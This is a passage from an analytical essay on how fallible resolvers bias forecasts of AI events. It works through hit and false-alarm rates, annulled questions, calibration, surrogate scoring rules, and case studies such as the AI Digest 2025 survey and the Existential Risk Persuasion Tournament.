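Even when forecasts under rival definitions stand side by side, each is a forecast of what a resolver will declare. A government planning for AI wants to know about the events themselves. The formula for a fallible panel applies to any resolver who never annuls a question:

P(Yes verdict) = hit rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*),

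where *p* is the chance that the concept will apply under the government's own definition.

### Rare events look too likely

Suppose forecasters think there is a 10% chance of a serious AI incident next year. Suppose also that the resolver has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, perhaps because newspapers call some harmless failures serious. The chance of a Yes verdict is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18. An official who reads 18% as the chance of an incident will overestimate the risk by 80%.

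| Chance of the event | Chance of a Yes verdict | Share of Yes verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

The first two rows matter most for AI strategy, because many of the events governments worry about are unlikely in any one year. Resolution errors also mislead researchers who count Yes verdicts to estimate how often incidents happen. In the 10% row, half of those verdicts will be false alarms.

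### Working back to the event

As with a panel's verdict, an official can recover *p* by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the gap between the two rates. This turns the 18% back into 10% only if the forecasters were predicting the verdict and assumed roughly the same error rates. If they ignored the resolver and reported their 10% belief about the world, the correction gives (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0 and removes a real risk. The correction also requires that the concept have a yes-or-no answer under the user's definition and that the resolver not annul some kinds of cases more than others. An impossible result is a sign that something is wrong, as when a verdict forecast of 7% implies a probability of −4% at these rates.

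People who use a forecast seldom know whether the forecasters answered the headline or the written criteria. One report stated that Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems better than humans at all relevant tasks by 2042. When a reader asked how that followed from the question, the author replied that this was what they had thought AGI meant. Neither of Metaculus's main AGI questions requires anything close to that. The reader assumed that forecasters mostly follow the written criteria, but nobody knows how many read them. If most forecasters answered the headline, the author's paraphrase might have been closer to what they believed than the criteria were.

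A similar slip affected the reporting of AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the survey asked when machines would do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's analysis of the results described the milestone as every task, "seemingly including robotics". The median answer was 2030, so a reader of that description could wrongly conclude that respondents expected machines to outperform people at physical work such as plumbing by then.

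Such changes in wording can matter more than any resolver's mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two median dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

### False trends and weakened policy effects

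Now suppose that the resolver becomes more lenient, so that the false-alarm rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while the hit rate stays at 0.9. Forecasters who still give the incident a 10% chance should raise their forecasts of the verdict from

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135 to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.225.

A chart would show the risk rising by two thirds, although nobody had changed their mind about the world. Inverting the formula with the old rates would make things worse by putting the new risk at 21%. This is criteria drift, which critics also suspect in V-Dem's ratings. It affects rare events most, because the extra false alarms come from all the cases in which the event didn't happen.

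Comparisons between policies are distorted in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, so that officials can see how a decision would change the outcome. If the error rates are the same with and without a treaty, then

difference in verdicts = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × difference in real risk.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the difference shrinks to 0.8 of its real size. The first two rows below show a treaty that halves the risk of serious harm:

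| Condition | Real risk | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a Yes verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Treaty | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| No treaty, little reporting | 20% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Treaty with inspectors | 10% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 18.5% |

The treaty cuts the real risk by 10 percentage points but cuts the verdict forecast by only 8. A government that requires a reduction of at least 9 points and relies on the forecast would reject the treaty, even though the real reduction is large enough.

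The last two rows drop the assumption of equal rates. Inspectors find harms that would otherwise have stayed secret, and they also produce more reports that a resolver can misread. The treaty still halves the risk, but the forecasts make it look harmful. A question about a treaty should therefore rely on evidence that would be available with or without the treaty, such as deaths or insured losses, if such evidence captures the harm in question.

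### One hundred questions, twenty annulled

Annulments have little effect on a track record if they fall at random, but resolvers mostly annul difficult cases. Suppose a platform asks 100 questions about whether AI companies have paused for safety. A careful judge with unlimited time would divide them like this:

| Type of case | Questions | Real pauses | Forecast for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pause | 20 | 20 | 90% |
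| Clearly no pause | 60 | 0 | 10% |
| Borderline | 20 | 15 | 30% |

The real rate of pauses is 35%. If the resolver annuls all the borderline cases, the published record has 20 pauses in 80 questions, or 25%. Anyone who uses that rate as a base rate for next year will start 10 percentage points too low.

The forecasters' record suffers more. On the 80 scored questions, their average Brier score is an excellent 0.01. On the borderline cases it would have been

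(15 × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.39,

which would have brought the average for all 100 questions to 0.086. The published score is more than eight times better, and the missing cases are exactly the ones on which a government would most need advice.

### One resolver and many questions

Averaging many questions removes errors only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose half of all resolvers are strict, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and half are lenient, with a rate of 15%. A researcher looks at questions where the event didn't happen and measures the share that resolved Yes. She expects 10%, with this much random variation (one standard deviation, in percentage points):

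| Number of questions | A new resolver for each question | The same resolver for all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

With one resolver, the uncertainty never falls below 5 points, because adding questions doesn't help determine whether that resolver is strict or lenient. Even a correlation of only about 0.03 between any two errors limits any number of questions with one resolver to the precision of about 36 questions with separate resolvers.

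A single person or team often resolves most or all of the questions in a set. Metaculus's staff resolve most of the questions in its indexes. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland was in charge of resolution decisions for the whole AI Digest survey and also chose the scoring method. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, although three of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their results are not evidence of favoritism, but if Lifland tended to read borderline evidence as a sign of fast progress, that could have affected every question that required judgment.

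### Why calibration doesn't reveal the bias

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 18% chance happen 18% of the time. On 100 questions like the first example, they would forecast 18% each time, and the resolver would declare Yes about 18 times. Their calibration would look perfect, though only 10 of the events had happened. Someone who forecast the true 10% would look worse, with an expected Brier score of 0.154 against 0.148.

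The same holds for the other distortions. Forecasters who notice a resolver becoming lenient and adjust will stay calibrated, and annulled questions never enter the calculation. Only a second judgment, made independently of the resolver, can reveal the problem.

Summary statistics can hide forecasting errors even when forecasts are scored against declared outcomes. Polymarket reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before resolution. But Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, found that 74% of its settled Yes/No markets had resolved No, so a low price was usually right. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, they found that prices one day before the first report had correctly predicted only 56%.

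### Scoring forecasts with a flawed verdict

If someone knows the error rates, a correction can go into the score itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, designed scores that use a flawed verdict but match, on average, what the truth would have given. Let *S*₁ be a forecast's ordinary score if the event happened and *S*₀ its score if it didn't, and write *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The corrected scores are

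after a Yes verdict: [(1 − *f*)*S*₁ − (1 − *h*)*S*₀] / (*h* − *f*)

after a No verdict: [*hS*₀ − *fS*₁] / (*h* − *f*).

If the event happened, the first score applies with probability *h* and the second with probability 1 − *h*. In the weighted sum, the *S*₀ terms cancel and *S*₁ is left. If the event didn't happen, the *S*₁ terms cancel and *S*₀ is left.

Here are the corrected Brier scores for someone who believes that the event has a 10% chance and the Yes verdict an 18% chance (lower is still better):

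| Forecast | Score after Yes | Score after No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.090 |
| 18% | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.096 |

She now does best by reporting her belief about the event. Under the ordinary score she would have done best with 18%.

The correction makes scores noisier, so a platform would need far more questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. For a 10% forecast, the gap between the Yes score and the No score is 0.8 under the ordinary rule, 1.0 with the rates above, and 4.0 if the resolver has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. If the two rates are equal, the verdict is unrelated to the event and no correction is possible.

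Finding the error rates is harder, and *Replication Markets* (2020), an account of a project on whether scientific findings would replicate, describes it as the remaining challenge. Liu and Chen's solution starts from how often one, two or three randomly chosen people answer Yes to the same question. Three equations then give the error rates, if the organizer knows whether most of the events happened. *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, the later journal version by Liu, Wang and Chen, also estimates the rates from forecasters' own reports.

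The 2018 method assumes that people's errors are independent once the truth is known. This may be reasonable for art prices, on which the Replication Markets team tried surrogate scores. It is a poor assumption for a contested AI concept, because a shared mistake would be counted as accuracy. A platform could instead have independent judges review a random sample of its closed questions against one stated definition. This would give usable error rates, but only for that definition.

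### Labels that companies and governments can manage

The people a question is about can also change the resolver's error rates. A label such as "paused for safety" or "high risk" can bring them praise, regulation or lost sales, so they have a reason to influence how the question is resolved.

Avoiding a label lowers the hit rate, which is the chance that a question resolves yes when the true answer is yes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Companies are in the best position to measure that share, but they may not want to develop or publish such measures because of competition, regulation and their reputations, as Sarma and colleagues also warn. Suppose forecasters give the threshold a 30% chance of being crossed and the false-alarm rate is 0.05. If companies' silence cuts the hit rate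 from 0.9 to 0.5, the forecast that the question will resolve yes falls from 30.5% to 18.5%. Officials would then see a lower forecast because companies had withheld evidence, even though forecasters still gave the threshold a 30% chance.

The false-alarm rate rises when companies or governments take minor steps to earn a label. A company that wants credit for caution can stop a minor training run for a few days, and if resolvers accept enough of these stops, the forecast will rise as it did in the drift example. A government that wants to be seen regulating AI can pass a law with few binding duties. Governments can also avoid the word "regulation" by acting through export controls, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, though it may have had other reasons for using them.

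Labels can also be precautionary. OpenAI's rules include a "High" risk level for models that could help with biological weapons. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company in *Risky Business* for giving ChatGPT Agent this label without definitive evidence. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that OpenAI had been unable to rule out that ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help people make such weapons. This is sensible safety policy, but a question that uses the label to judge whether AI can help a novice build a weapon will have more false alarms and fewer misses than one that requires proof.

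Forecasters can misjudge companies' incentives to disclose results. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents expected companies to hold back high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the median forecast was 62% when the best result was 82%. Adjusting a forecast for a company's supposed motives can therefore make it less accurate.

### How large are the errors in practice?

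No study has directly measured how much resolution errors bias forecasts about contested AI events. The closest measurements come from questions that are much easier to resolve.

Bosse and colleagues estimated that their automated resolver was wrong 4.9% of the time (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%), based on four mistakes an expert found in a sample of 100 questions. If about 29 of the 100 should have resolved Yes, the same share as in the full set, the one wrong Yes and one wrong No among the four mistakes imply a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a hit rate of about 96%. Those rates would turn a 10% chance into an 11% forecast, which hardly matters. But the expert checked the resolver against the written criteria, so a verdict that followed bad criteria would have counted as correct.

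Fan and colleagues dated geopolitical events from news reports and reproduced Polymarket's outcomes for 98% of the related markets. They had kept only events that a single report could settle and dropped those whose dates conflicted with the market. The 2% disagreement rate is therefore probably lower than the rate across Polymarket as a whole.

The AI Digest survey comes closer to AI strategy. Its 421 respondents forecast eleven items for the end of 2025, and at least seven of these needed some judgment:

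| Item | Median forecast | Declared outcome | What needed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | The question named 7 tasks, but the best score covered only 5 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | The best run covered 39 of 40 tasks |
| OSWorld, a test of computer use | 60% | 72.6% | The tasks had changed during the year |
| OpenAI reports a High risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | OpenAI had replaced the category |
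| OpenAI reports a High risk for persuasion | 40% | Annulled | OpenAI had dropped the category |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | xAI had bought the social network X |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | The answer depended on which months to average |

Most of these decisions made little difference. The Cybench result would have been between 80% and 82.5% with all 40 tasks, and a forecast of $16 billion for X's revenue would be wrong under any reasonable estimate. But after Epoch AI had published its analysis, the organizers revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

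The weapons item changed most. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, announced that it would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new rules covered only biological and chemical risks and defined them differently. Epoch AI's later account of the results lists the item as Yes and suggests that GPT-5.2 met the old standard. Both decisions are defensible, and the choice has a large effect on the median's average Brier score for OpenAI's risk levels:

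| Treatment of the weapons item | Items scored | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.26 |
| Annulled | 2 | 0.14 |
| No | 3 | 0.12 |

If the question resolves Yes, the median forecaster did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, but annulling the question makes the same forecasts look quite good.

Even when a question is resolved correctly, it can be unclear how wrong a forecaster was. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reviewed her forecast of about $17 billion for the three companies' revenue. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but she had misread it as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She also suspects that the survey's figure for 2024 was too low, in which case her expected growth rate was less mistaken than it looked.

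People draw strategic conclusions from results like these. The AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI in 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. The revised OSWorld score weakens the claim that they were about right, because it means the median forecast missed two of the five benchmarks by more than 12 points. Epoch AI's comparison also weakens the inference from benchmark accuracy to timelines, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner.

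The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Many concerned measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, the price of hydrogen and carbon dioxide captured from the air.

The resolution of one AI item is debatable. The institute counted AI systems' gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but its own chart describes the forecasts as being about *winning* a gold medal. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021), was still open that August with an estimate one year away. Leaving the item out would change little, though. Across four AI results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes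 an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12.2% and 30.0%, so both groups still underestimated AI, superforecasters by more.

These clean results may be weak evidence about contested questions. The tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists won't resolve until 2030. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk, so we can't use accuracy on questions such as hydrogen prices to decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust.

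### Are these errors small beside disagreement among forecasters?

Even so, these errors may matter little, because forecasters disagree by far more than a few percentage points. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In the study of conditional trees, experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 17% on average and superforecasters at 0.25%, a gap that no plausible resolver could produce.

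I think the objection is right about comparisons between groups that far apart, but wrong about combined forecasts. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement among individuals, and in the tournament the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters expect from the same resolver, so a bias that is a small part of one person's error can be a large part of the combined forecast's error.

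Resolution errors can also hide disagreement. If the experts and superforecasters gave those same probabilities, 17% and 0.25% respectively, for some lesser disaster that a resolver could later judge, one group would consider it 68 times as likely as the other did. But if the resolver had a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, their published forecasts of its verdict would be 23.6% and 10.2%, which differ by a factor of only 2.3.

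Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. It is hard to tell from these forecasts whether the experts expect faster progress or think Bostrom is more likely to affirm AGI wrongly. Suppose both groups put the chance of AGI by then at 1% and expect him to recognize it 90% of the time. Their forecasts would still be 1% and 9% if superforecasters thought he had a 0.1% chance of affirming it wrongly and experts thought he had an 8% chance. That probably isn't the main explanation, since the experts also gave higher probabilities to fast progress on the benchmarks. Tournament organizers could have settled the matter by asking each group how likely Bostrom was to be wrong.
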